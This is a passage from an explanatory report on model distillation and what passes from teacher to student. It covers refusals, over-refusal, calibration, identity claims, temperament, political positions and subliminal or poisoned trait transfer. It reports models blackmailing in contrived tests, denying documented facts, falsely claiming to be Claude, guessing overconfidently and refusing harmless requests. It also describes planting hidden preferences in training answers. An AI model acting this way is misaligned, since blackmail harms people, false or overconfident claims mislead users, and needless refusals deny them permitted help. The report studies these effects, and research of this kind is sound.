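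The method of distillation matters when refusals are rare. Written answers can replace the teacher's probabilities only if there are enough of them, and a limited sample may not include rare behaviour. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with teachers that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' written answers learned little of this behaviour, while students trained to match the probabilities could learn substantially more. A developer who copies a proprietary model usually has only the written answers, so a refusal the teacher gives only in unusual circumstances will probably not transfer unless the developer uses prompts that elicit it.

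However, matching the teacher's probabilities is not always safer than training on reference answers alone. In the Dolly experiment, it gave the Llama and Gemma students higher attack success rates on HarmBench. The probabilities carry more information about the teacher, but on harmless prompts very little of it concerns refusal.

When a dataset contains refusals, its other examples matter too. Tülu 3's data also included harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and most of it concerned other skills. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used only prompts meant to draw out harm, and a third of the replies were partly helpful. Harmless requests that sound dangerous show a student what to refuse, because they get clearly different responses from dangerous ones. Careful partial answers to dangerous requests may make that distinction less clear, at least for a small student that cannot see the teacher's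 reasons. No experiment has compared the two approaches directly, so this is only a likely explanation of why Tülu 3 succeeded and the other project failed.

The student's initial compliance rate may matter most. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment, the models that complied most often with WildJailbreak requests at the start were the most likely to become safer. The three Qwen models with initial compliance rates above 35 per cent each became safer with at least six of the seven teachers. Qwen2.5 7B, which started at 24.8 per cent, became safer with only two, and Llama 3.2 1B, at 18.7 per cent, with only one. This would make sense if copied refusals partly overwrite a model's own, because a student that already refuses well may then get worse, while one that rarely refuses has little to lose. Five students are too few to be sure, and the models differ in other ways.

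This would also explain why Tülu 3, which was built from base models, gained so much from its safety data. Gemma 2 2B, which lost the most in the o1-mini experiment, was already a cautious assistant. A small developer who starts from a base model therefore has more to gain from copied refusals than one who adjusts an assistant that Meta or Google has already trained.

The result can also differ by language. After training on o1-mini's replies, Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to 4.4 per cent of prompts in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, up from 2.7 per cent. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the rate rose from 8.0 to 14.1 per cent. The training data contained no Swahili or Javanese. Before training, 87 per cent of Qwen's Swahili answers were garbled or irrelevant. After training, about 10 per cent fewer of its answers in these two languages were garbled or irrelevant, but unsafe answers rose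 by about as much because the model had become fluent enough to give harmful ones. Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers in both languages fell by about 3 per cent.

Language may also account for some of the results for DeepSeek's models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 8B recognised risky content in Chinese more often after distillation because the training data contained many Chinese examples, which the original model had lacked. A developer who tests a distilled model only in English could miss improvements or declines in other languages.

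### Over-refusal

Most of these studies measured only whether students refused harmful requests. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on such a test, so a fall in attack success can hide a loss of usefulness. The monoculture objection predicts that students will copy a teacher's mistaken refusals along with the justified ones, and tests that use only harmful requests can't detect this.

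*SafeSteer* (2026) measured over-refusal directly. The researchers altered a model's internal signals so that it refused nearly every request, harmless or not, and used it to teach safety to a student model. They then gave the teacher, the student and the original model 805 harmless instructions from a test called AlpacaEval. The teacher refused almost all of them, but neither the student nor the original model showed over-refusal. A student therefore does not always copy its teacher's over-refusal, at least when developers design the training to avoid it.

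The test was easy, however, because AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the team counted the student's refusals by searching for typical phrases, which would miss an evasive answer. A frontier model's mistaken refusals also differ from those of a teacher that refuses everything. They cluster around subjects such as drugs or self-harm, where the training data also includes justified refusals and the student has more trouble telling the two apart.

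The best figures for deliberate copying still come from Tülu 3 and the Tülu 2 model trained on WildJailbreak. Both were trained on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and both seldom refused harmless requests. Neither project tested whether its model refused the same harmless requests as GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which wrote many of the training answers. That test would show whether particular mistakes transfer.

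Pathmanathan and Huang measured general ability, which is only a rough guide to over-refusal. Their Qwen2.5 14B student answered 75.3 per cent of knowledge questions correctly when trained with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but 27.4 per cent when trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The questions covered subjects such as anatomy, chemistry and computer security, so refusals could explain some of the drop. But the smaller teacher's poor reasoning is at least as likely a cause.

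### What remains for ordinary users

Anyone with an open model's weights can train away its inherited refusals, as they can any others. The inherited refusals still benefit ordinary users, such as the pupils with the tutoring program. Most of them will never try to trick the model, but one might ask it about overdoses while in distress.

For such users, the Dolly experiment is fairly reassuring. On AdvBench, which consists of direct harmful instructions, the students complied with no more than 5.9 per cent of requests even after the most damaging training. The large losses came on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which cover a wider range of harmful behaviour. A model that has lost some caution may still refuse a blunt request for instructions to hurt somebody, but be less reliable when the request is unusual or less obviously harmful.

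The tutoring company is more likely than its pupils to weaken the model's refusals. Training the model further on thousands of harmless lessons may do so by accident, as in the Dolly experiment. Refusals can also weaken without any further training. When Budathoki and colleagues sent harmful requests to the original Llama 3.2 3B as plain text, without the chat template, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2 to 35.4 per cent. A programmer who leaves the template out of an app might not notice, because the model still answers ordinary questions.

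The company can guard against this by keeping some refusals and near-misses in its own training data, which barely reduced Tülu 3's other skills. It can also retest the model in the form pupils will use, and those tests need to be in Swahili if the pupils write in Swahili.

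## Whether honesty and character transfer

A pupil using the tutoring program will often ask for facts but rarely for anything the model should refuse, so the model's honesty matters more to that pupil than its refusals. Researchers study one part of honesty called calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70 per cent confidence in each, about 70 of them are correct.

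The student model is also exposed to the teacher's character, which includes its tone, its temperament, how it describes itself and the positions it takes on disputed subjects. Both honesty and character might transfer through the teacher's everyday answers, without anyone asking for them.

### The first copies of ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several groups trained small open models on its conversations and reported that the copies were nearly as good. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. People had posted these conversations online, including about 50,000 conversations on the website ShareGPT.

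At first the copies looked excellent. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The team also measured how closely the copies matched ChatGPT's style. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which is roughly the closest match a copy could achieve.

| Measure (%) | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
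|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13 | 81 | 83 |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2 | 48 | 55 |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57 | 98 | 98 |

Tone changed fastest. The share of answers in an authoritative tone had already reached 99 per cent after 20 million tokens.

The copies' knowledge did not improve with their style. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 per cent before training and 10 per cent afterwards. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15 per cent, while ChatGPT scored 31. Part of this fall may come from a mismatch in format, as the team itself suspected, because the test accepts only exact matches and the training taught the models to chat. When the team trained the models on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of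 the test, the smaller model scored 22 per cent and the larger 27.

In one example, someone asked how actor-critic, a machine-learning method, improves on an older one. The copy's answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors, which may be why they rated the copies so highly.

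The copies also became less toxic, learning to abstain much as ChatGPT does on prompts that tend to provoke abusive text. This early result supports the favourable case, but it concerns an easier kind of restraint than honesty. When ChatGPT is right to refuse an offensive prompt, its copy usually is too, but the same doesn't hold for saying "I don't know", because the two models may know different things.

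Developers now work on a much larger scale and start small models from much better base models. By Nathan Lambert's estimate, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was more than 130 times the most that the Berkeley team used. OpenAI's student models picked up cyber skills from a stronger model's work, which shows that abilities can transfer after all. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for this, arguing that the main obstacle was weak open base models and that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's persona.

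When a student model is more capable, there are fewer questions that only its teacher can answer. But some will remain as long as the teacher has more knowledge, and training on those questions is what makes a student dishonest.

### Why "I don't know" is hard to copy

The AI researcher Leo Gao described the problem for models that imitate people, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). A person who writes example answers often knows things that the model does not. If $x$ is what the person writes and $h$ is the hidden knowledge behind it, a model that imitates the person perfectly follows

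$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

This is equivalent to guessing $h$ according to the model's own estimate of how likely each value is, then writing as though the guess were an observed fact. The model therefore copies the person's confidence without the knowledge that justified it. Gao warned that this fails silently, because nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed.

In 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but would also make up more facts, The Decoder reported. He gave the example of a question asking for the title of the film about Han Solo. Training on ChatGPT's answer teaches the small model to say what it knows if its earlier training included the title, and to answer without knowing if it didn't.

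For example, a developer might train a student model on a frontier model's correct answer that a small town's bridge opened in 1911. The student has never read about this bridge. Training on this answer is harmless if the student only memorises the date, but it may also learn to answer questions about bridges by plainly stating a year. Asked when a different bridge opened, it would then pick a plausible year and state it as firmly as the frontier model would.

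Conversely, training on a teacher model's answers can teach a student model to deny knowledge it has. Suppose the teacher's training data ended in 2024 and the student's ended in 2026. The developer asks who won an election in 2025, and the teacher honestly replies that it doesn't know. The student does know, but training on that reply teaches it to say it doesn't. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) pointed out this risk for models trained on GPT outputs.

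Both mistakes can occur in the same model. Suppose that the teacher knows the answers to 90 of every 100 questions on some subject and admits ignorance on the other ten, while the student knows only 30. If the student copies how often the teacher admits ignorance, but not the reasons, its answers to 100 new questions would on average look like this:

| | Student knows the answer | Student does not know the answer |
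|---|---|---|
| Student gives an answer | 27 | 63 |
| Student says it doesn't know | 3 | 7 |

Although every example it trained on was honest, the student model guesses on 63 of the 70 questions it can't answer and withholds answers to three of the 30 it can.

A real student model would probably do better than this. Schulman thought that language models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least to simple questions. Teachers and students also tend to be ignorant of the same obscure subjects, so a student could learn to connect admissions of ignorance with its own uncertainty. This fails on questions the teacher finds easy and the student finds hard, because the examples there all show confidence.

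Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning, because it scores the student's own answers. Goldberg suggested high scores for correct answers, low ones for admitting ignorance and heavy penalties for errors. If the scores are $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ respectively, a student with probability $p$ of being right does best to answer only when

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

If the student scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −2 for a wrong answer, it should answer only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The threshold applies to the student's own chance of success, so the teacher's knowledge no longer matters. But Goldberg acknowledged that such rewards are hard to get right, and that a model might learn to say "I don't know" too often. Gao made a similar case for reinforcement learning but warned that models can exploit flaws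 in the scoring.

The remedy doesn't require copying a frontier model, though one could help with the scoring. A developer that stops after fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers skips the part of training most likely to teach the student its own limits.

### Calibration in distilled models

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its preferred option on multiple-choice questions. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5 per cent, but it was right only 44.7 per cent of the time. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities had 48 per cent confidence and 26.6 per cent accuracy. The student inherited the teacher's overconfidence, although the gap between its confidence and accuracy was smaller, at 21 points compared with 30.

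The same study also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals. The probe was 52 per cent confident and 50.3 per cent accurate, so the teacher's internal signals supported much better estimates than its output did. A student that learned from the probe was 35.5 per cent confident and 29.4 per cent accurate. This is encouraging for developers who own the teacher or use an open one, but customers of a proprietary service cannot read the model's internal signals and can collect only its overconfident answers.

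*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3 14B on data from the same source, changing only the confidence figure attached to each answer. The figures came from a probe's estimates for one version, from how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly for another, and from the model's own stated confidence for the third. Each version's pattern of confidence followed the figures in its training data, even on subjects outside that data. Student models can therefore learn better calibration from good confidence figures, but a frontier model's ordinary answers do not include them.

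*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) studies a related method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher version sees extra evidence, such as the correct solution, and the student version learns to match its probabilities without seeing that evidence. The paper proves that if the evidence helps, the teacher's success rate is on average higher than the student's. A student that imitates the teacher's confidence therefore learns to be more confident than its own success rate justifies. This is Gao's argument with the solution in place of the expert's knowledge. A separate frontier model used as the teacher could have the same effect because it knows more than the student, though the study did not test this.

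The team tested two existing forms of the method, SDFT and SDPO, on science questions. The corrected form replaces the teacher's confidence with the share of the student's attempts that were correct.

| Model | Training | Stated confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 89.7 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | SDFT | 97.2 | 49.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | SDPO | 93.5 | 80.6 | 12.9 |
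| Qwen3 8B | SDPO, corrected | 77.0 | 80.3 | −3.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 83.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | SDFT | 88.2 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | SDPO | 94.9 | 63.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | SDPO, corrected | 86.7 | 64.0 | 22.7 |

In the results from Zhang, Peng and colleagues, models were badly overconfident before distillation and somewhat less so after it. Stated confidence rose in every case, including on a second test of using software tools, but accuracy rose more. These results are milder than the paper's conclusion that distillation traps models in severe overconfidence. The correction brought Qwen's stated confidence close to its accuracy with almost no loss of correct answers, but it left a large gap for Olmo.

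The study also found that nearly all the models it tested on science questions were overconfident, including proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This weakens the favourable case's premise that the teacher model behaves better than the models small developers would otherwise release. Frontier models may refuse dangerous requests more reliably, but on this evidence a student model that copied their confidence perfectly would still be overconfident.

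A teacher model's guidance sometimes favours wrong answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had small Gemma and Qwen models answer questions several times, then checked which answers a larger model from the same family would have encouraged in training. In mathematics, the teacher's signal favoured a wrong answer over a right one for about 22 to 39 per cent of the questions. On one test of specialised knowledge, the Qwen teachers favoured the wrong answer for 60 to 66 per cent, and the largest teacher did worst. Zhan and colleagues attribute the confident errors they saw in some students to these misleading signals, among other causes, but did not establish how much each cause contributes.

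Distillation can also aim at honesty directly. The method in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) first trains a model to judge how reliable its reasoning is and to make only claims it considers sound. Small models often struggle with this, so a stronger teacher then guides them token by token. The teacher responds to the student's own attempts, so its guidance can address the student's typical mistakes. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for each token, so customers of most proprietary services cannot use it.

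These experiments all use short questions. An AI agent that works through many steps has more opportunities to go wrong, because each error changes what it faces next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a distilled agent will reach situations that its teacher could handle but it can't, so confidence estimates fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic. The review describes the transfer of calibration to small agents as largely untested.

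### Learning to call itself Claude

Self-description passes from teacher to student much more readily than calibration. Some open models misidentify themselves, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which sometimes claims to be Claude when users ask in English. Many people take this as a sign of distillation. A 2026 experiment showed how little training it takes. Researchers had several frontier models answer 1,000 everyday questions and removed every example that named a model or a laboratory. They trained open models on each set of answers and, for comparison, on answers written by people. They then asked the trained models 22 questions about identity, eight times each.

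The base version of Olmo 3 32B claimed to be Claude in 2.8 per cent of its replies after training on human answers. It did so in 52.8 per cent after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and in 54.0 per cent after training on those of the newer Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o's answers raised the share of replies claiming to be a GPT model from 45.5 to 70.5 per cent. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on Olmo.

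The base model's training data probably explains this. Olmo's web data contained many conversations with earlier chatbots, with 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT but only 65,831 of DeepSeek. A base model trained on such text learns how each chatbot writes and what it calls itself. When later training makes the model write like Claude, it also introduces itself as Claude. The students usually named an older and more widely discussed model than the one that had taught them. The effect was generally stronger in base models trained on more recent web data, and Pythia, the oldest model in the group, showed no effect when trained on GPT-4o's answers.

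To test whether style was the cause, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in caveman style, with clumsy grammar and no formatting. They used the rewrites to train three open assistants that had responded strongly to the originals. The effect almost disappeared in two of them. The third, DeepSeek V3.1, kept 28 percentage points of its original 66-point effect, so it must have learned something from the content as well.

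The identity effect depends on information the student already has about the teacher, so it is a different mechanism from subliminal learning. In the original experiments on subliminal learning, a trait passed from teacher to student only when the two had the same or closely matched base models. Olmo and Claude have different base models.

The experiment used one training run per case, so small differences between models mean little. Assistants that had already been post-trained gave much less consistent results than base models. Some barely changed, probably because their developers had firmly taught them what they were, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo. A model's claim to be Claude is weak evidence that its developer copied Claude, because a light change of tone can produce the claim and ordinary post-training can suppress it.

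A false claim of identity is also slightly dishonest in itself. A pupil whose tutoring program claims to be Claude may trust it as much as Claude, although Anthropic never tested the program.

### Temperament and other habits

Other traits can also transfer, including some that a student model has no reason to associate with a famous name. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* studied three odd habits of its Gemini models. The models expressed distress when a user kept telling them they were wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 of Olmo 3's training prompts. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the two models that had taught Olmo.

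Blackmail and doubt about the date depended largely on which model wrote the answers. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when Olmo's original teachers were. The strength of these habits in students broadly followed their strength in the teacher, though students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more. Distress fell whichever model wrote the answers, so it seems to depend on Gemini's own training prompts.

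The habit of doubting the date is a failure of self-knowledge, much like the election example. A teacher that is wrong about what it can know passes on that mistake through the way it answers. Removing the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date hardly helped, because the remaining answers still showed the habit. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with answers from Olmo's teachers removed the habit.

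These results come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage where most copying happens. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that Gemini models that had only had base training and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished products on tests of safety and misconduct. Later reinforcement learning changed little. If the same is true of other model families, the example answers a developer chooses will largely determine how its model behaves, but the team limits its claim to Gemini.

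Arthur Conmy independently reproduced some of the findings with open models in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses unusual distress when users keep correcting it. Conmy had it answer 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, removed every example in which a judge detected negative emotion, and trained a base Qwen model on the rest. The student still expressed more distress than one taught by a Llama model, though much less intensely than Gemma. Its average distress score was about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

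Conmy also checked whether the student was distressed because it identified as Gemma. When he removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but was just as distressed. A student can therefore inherit its teacher's temperament without its identity, so teaching the student its correct name does not necessarily remove the rest of the teacher's character.

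Some attempts to transfer dispositions failed. Gemma 4's readiness to blackmail did not pass to the base Qwen model, but in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which was already a trained assistant, the blackmail rate rose from about 5 to 26 per cent. Conmy could not confidently explain the difference.

### Disputed positions

The evidence on whether political positions transfer is mixed. In the identity experiment, the researchers trained Alibaba's assistant Qwen3.5 397B on Claude's answers. It then claimed to be Claude in 40.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 4.0 per cent after training on human answers. The researchers also asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4, which it had learned from, had called the status of Taiwan "complex and contested". The Qwen model had picked up Claude's name and manner, but it kept Alibaba's political positions and called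 Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times.

Conmy found the reverse with a smaller student. The teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. He trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on the teacher's answers to Olmo's 20,000 ordinary prompts, only four of which touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. Even when he removed those four, training raised the share of facts the Llama model denied from about 1 per cent to about 35 per cent. This is the clearest measurement of a student learning to state falsehoods from a teacher's unrelated answers.

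The two students differed in ways that could explain the conflict. The large Qwen model already had firm positions from its developer's post-training, and it trained on only 1,000 answers. The Llama model had no post-training, so it had few established positions to override, and it trained on 20 times as many answers. That would fit the refusal experiments, in which the student's starting point mattered as much as the teacher. But neither experiment varied these conditions separately. The initial rate may also have been low because a base model that rambles instead of answering rarely denies anything. Conmy reports that colleagues suspect general political content in the training data caused some of the effect.

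A developer whose model inherits such falsehoods can correct them with a small number of good answers. Conmy added 660 prompts about China to the training data. The student's rate of denial rose to 48 per cent when Qwen answered the prompts, but fell to about 5 per cent when Gemma 3, which is more honest on these subjects, answered them. These results suggest that honest answers protect a student better than filtering, which the Allen Institute used with Olmo 3, provided that the developer knows which questions to ask.

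## Whether the teacher's faults transfer

Training on honest answers about China corrected a student model because its developer knew which questions to ask. A frontier model probably has faults that its developer has not found, and nobody can write corrective answers for those. Some experiments suggest that such faults can pass to a student through text even if no reader could detect them in it.

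### Traits hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. This student came to prefer owls, although its training data never mentioned them. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, note that the method also worked with computer code and written reasoning, and that a teacher trained to behave harmfully produced harmful students.

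Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. Call these weights $\theta_0$, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that taught the teacher to love owls. On an input $x$, the teacher's output now differs from the original model's by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ records how much the output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

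$$\Delta_S = \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's new trait, whatever the inputs are about.

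A model with only two weights shows why. Suppose both weights start at 0, the second one controls the love of owls, and the model's answer to a number question is the sum of the two. Training the teacher to love owls raises its second weight to 1, so its answer becomes 1 while the student's is still 0. Training the student to match raises both of its weights to 0.5, because both affect the answer equally. The student now gives the same answer as the teacher, and its owl weight has moved halfway to the teacher's. In a model with a different origin, the second weight might control something else.

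The proof gives only the direction of a small step, not the size of the effect, and it does not cover models with different starting weights. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that earlier work found almost no transfer in one such case, with Qwen models trained on data from GPT-4o.

This limit should reassure developers who train open models on answers from Claude or GPT. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of these models private, so an outside developer's student almost always starts from different weights. The risk is greater when the teacher is a modified version of the student's own base model, for example when a hobbyist trains one copy of Llama on the answers of another. Small developers may prefer open teachers to avoid the proprietary companies' terms of use, but open teachers are more likely to share the student's starting weights.

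### How much a weakened teacher weakens its student

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* measured this risk for refusals. In two open assistants, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers suppressed the internal signal that makes the model refuse, at several strengths, while it answered 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained an unaltered copy of the same model on the answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on answers the model had written without suppression.

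The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Strength of interference | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The study summarises each pair of results as a transfer ratio:

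$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $S$ is the student's compliance rate and $T$ is the teacher's. A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the teacher's loss of safety, and 1 means it inherited all of it. At the highest strength, Qwen's ratio was (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, and Llama's was 0.32.

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student grew steadily less safe along with its teacher. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 had firmer safety training, which resisted the signal up to a point. If so, a teacher's mild faults may not affect a student that already has firm safety training.

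The figures are rough because they rest on 100 prompts and one judge. At the greatest strength, 19 per cent of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled. The researchers did not test interference in a random direction, so some of the damage might come simply from disturbing a teacher's internal signals, whatever the direction.

Askin and colleagues studied a more serious fault. They trained models to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used them as teachers for copies of the original model. The students trained on harmless prompts, and a filter removed any teacher answer that looked harmful. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6.7 per cent of test questions before this training, and its harmful teachers did so for 83.3 per cent on average. Students trained on the teachers' written answers gave harmful answers to 57.6 per cent.

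In one version of the experiment, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored each token, but the harmful behaviour still transferred. The average rate of harmful answers was 67.2 per cent, higher than when the student trained on answers written by the teacher. In a similar test with Qwen3 14B, filtering out the 15 to 20 per cent of the student's answers that looked harmful made no difference.

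The subject of the training data mattered much more. When the students trained on mathematics problems, the rate was only about 25 per cent, even though they saw more than six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which faults pass on and the data determine to what extent. A student trained only on a teacher's mathematics therefore takes on less of its character than one trained on its advice, at least when the two models share an origin.

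### Transfer between model families

Two groups of researchers have since reported unwanted traits passing between models of different origin. Draganov and colleagues did this deliberately to show how an attacker could influence someone else's model. They instructed a teacher to favour a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, then removed every answer where they could detect that preference. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96 per cent of its answers to questions about its favourites, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 74 per cent. Both rates were zero without the planted preference.

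The effect was unpredictable. Gemma 4 named Reagan only 6 per cent of the time after the same training, although it is closer to the teacher than Qwen or Llama. Filters built to catch the exact preference did not reliably stop the transfer, and neither did having another model rewrite every answer. Asking the finished models directly about their preferences was more useful. It raised suspicion in every test of the simple version of the attack, compared with 30 per cent of tests on a clean model. It worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

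Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn similar associations from web text, such as between certain turns of phrase and Britain, so one model's wording can influence another. Arthur Conmy, in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, doubts that the signal is hidden and suggests that the filters may have missed ordinary clues, such as London's reputation for rain or fish and chips. A well-informed filter did catch one answer that offered sympathy with the words "Oh, love, how dreadful", which sounds British without mentioning Britain.

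If Conmy is right, this is not subliminal learning, because a careful enough reader could find the clues. But this would help a developer little, because the developer would still have to know which preference to look for and read tens of thousands of answers for signs of it.

Google DeepMind and Conmy did the other work, tracing faults that nobody had planted. The DeepMind team pointed out that its student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different weights than its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so subliminal learning could not easily explain why the student picked up the teacher's readiness to blackmail. The team instead attributes it to Gemini's tendency to role-play. The blackmail test puts the model in a fictional company and gives it a compromising secret, and a model that plays along with fiction tends to act out the plot.

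Conmy's experiment supports this. In his data, 844 of the 20,000 prompts involved role-play. Deleting them left his student's blackmail rate unchanged at about 26 per cent. Keeping the prompts but replacing the answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. A developer inspecting the original answers would have had no reason to remove them, because users ask models to play parts in stories.

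The DeepMind team found that a student became more likely to blackmail when Gemini supplied the training answers for 89 of 10,000 prompts and Olmo 3's original teachers supplied the rest. All 89 prompts came from WildGuardMix, a safety collection, and at least one of the teachers had refused each of them. They are the sort of example a small developer would copy to make its model safer, which makes the result awkward for the favourable case. The blackmail scores were noisy, though, and the scenario was highly contrived, so the result needs repeating before developers change what they copy.

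Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* claims that traits also pass through records of AI agents' actions, where the way the teacher acts would carry the signal. This is a secondhand account on an anonymous website, so it deserves little weight.

### DeepSeek and GPT-OSS

The best-known negative result comes from CTGT, a company that builds specialised models for financial firms and other regulated businesses. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the study in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and checked whether the student had also picked up DeepSeek's reluctance to discuss sensitive Chinese subjects.

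The test used 152 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt concerned China and the other a similar subject elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human scores. Without the comparison within each pair, a model that avoids all painful history would look politically censored.

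Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* gives the scores for how much each model avoided the question:

| Model | Chinese subjects | Similar subjects elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

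Gorlla says that every student stayed within one point of its starting model, but in this table the DeepSeek-taught student moved by 1.8 points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the change was small and the student became slightly more forthcoming about China.

The study's results apply less to distillation in general than its title implies, because very little of DeepSeek's writing reached the student, GPT-OSS. When GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek wrote a short hint at that point. GPT-OSS then continued in its own words, and training covered roughly the next 100 tokens. None of the training material concerned sensitive Chinese subjects. By contrast, developers who distill a frontier model train on thousands of its complete answers.

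In Conmy's experiment, a Llama base model learned to deny documented facts after training on 20,000 complete answers from Qwen. GPT-OSS had already been trained as an assistant, with established behavior. Either the training data or the student's prior training could explain why Llama picked up its teacher's evasions and GPT-OSS did not.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* presents the result as a reason to worry less about Chinese models, but the experiment did not undo any censorship, because GPT-OSS never had it. Semafor also reports that CTGT tested only one pair of models, did not test safety prompts, and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The finding does support the narrow but useful conclusion that a bank that uses a Chinese model to correct another model's calculations probably won't end up with a model that avoids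 the subject of Tiananmen Square.

### Flattery, over-refusal and political slant

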